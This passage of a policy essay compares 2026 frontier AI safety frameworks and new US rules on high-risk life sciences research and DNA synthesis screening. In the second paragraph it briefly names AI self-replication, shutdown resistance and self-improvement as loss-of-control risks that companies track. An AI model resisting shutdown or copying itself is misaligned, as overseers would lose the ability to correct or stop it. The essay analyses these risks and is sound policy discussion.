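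All three thresholds are minimums, with no separate category for extinction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* explicitly included existential risk, but the 2025 definition doesn't mention it. An attack that killed 5,000 people and one that killed all 8.3 billion would both count as severe harm. OpenAI's Critical level in biology refers to "millions of deaths", which is well short of any existential threshold. These rules would therefore stay almost the same even if someone proved that no disease could kill everyone.

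The 2025 framework also does not rank narrow hazards against superintelligence. It calls for halting development at the Critical level in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Only self-improvement is mainly a concern about superintelligence, because OpenAI fears that very rapid progress could leave it unable to keep control. The framework is less strict about other aspects of loss of control. For example, it puts a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a category for further research.

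This arrangement has a practical basis. A danger receives full tracking only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, can be measured, and has effects that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria suit a biological attack much better than the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes. They may also favour familiar dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

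Other companies also combine the two kinds of danger. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks as well as for advanced autonomy and loss of control. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a policy for governments that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A separate part of the proposal covers how society could prepare for biological and cyber threats. The proposal would thus give developers the same duties for every danger and reserve the extra preparation mostly for narrow ones.

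### American rules on biology

The United States has acted on biological risks without waiting for agreement about AI. On 28 July 2026 the government released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for the riskiest research in the life sciences. The policy states that the potential benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. It restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and certain research abroad (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). All life-sciences research will also face stricter review and reporting, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

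Cobb notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new rules focus on the possible consequences of an experiment, which matters for AI-assisted design because a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. They cover experiments that would create or modify a dangerous agent from a computer-generated design. But the Congressional Research Service points out that they do not prohibit purely computational work, including developing software that could design new agents, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

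The government seems to want to monitor AI in biology without slowing it much. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also describes the administration's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. This approach keeps the benefits of design tools and focuses on the step where a design becomes a physical organism. It would fail if a dangerous design reached someone who could make the organism without federal funding or a supplier that screens orders.

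A second policy, which the White House released on 5 November 2026, addresses part of that problem. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the technical standards. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* had already tied federal funding to such purchases, but an executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it.

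The November policy applies only to recipients of federal money, so it falls short of what the AI executives asked for in June. Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a private buyer can still choose one that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service also cites a NIST warning that current screening tools might miss a dangerous sequence designed by AI. Suppliers and their customers are responsible for complying, but the developers of the AI that produced the design may not be.
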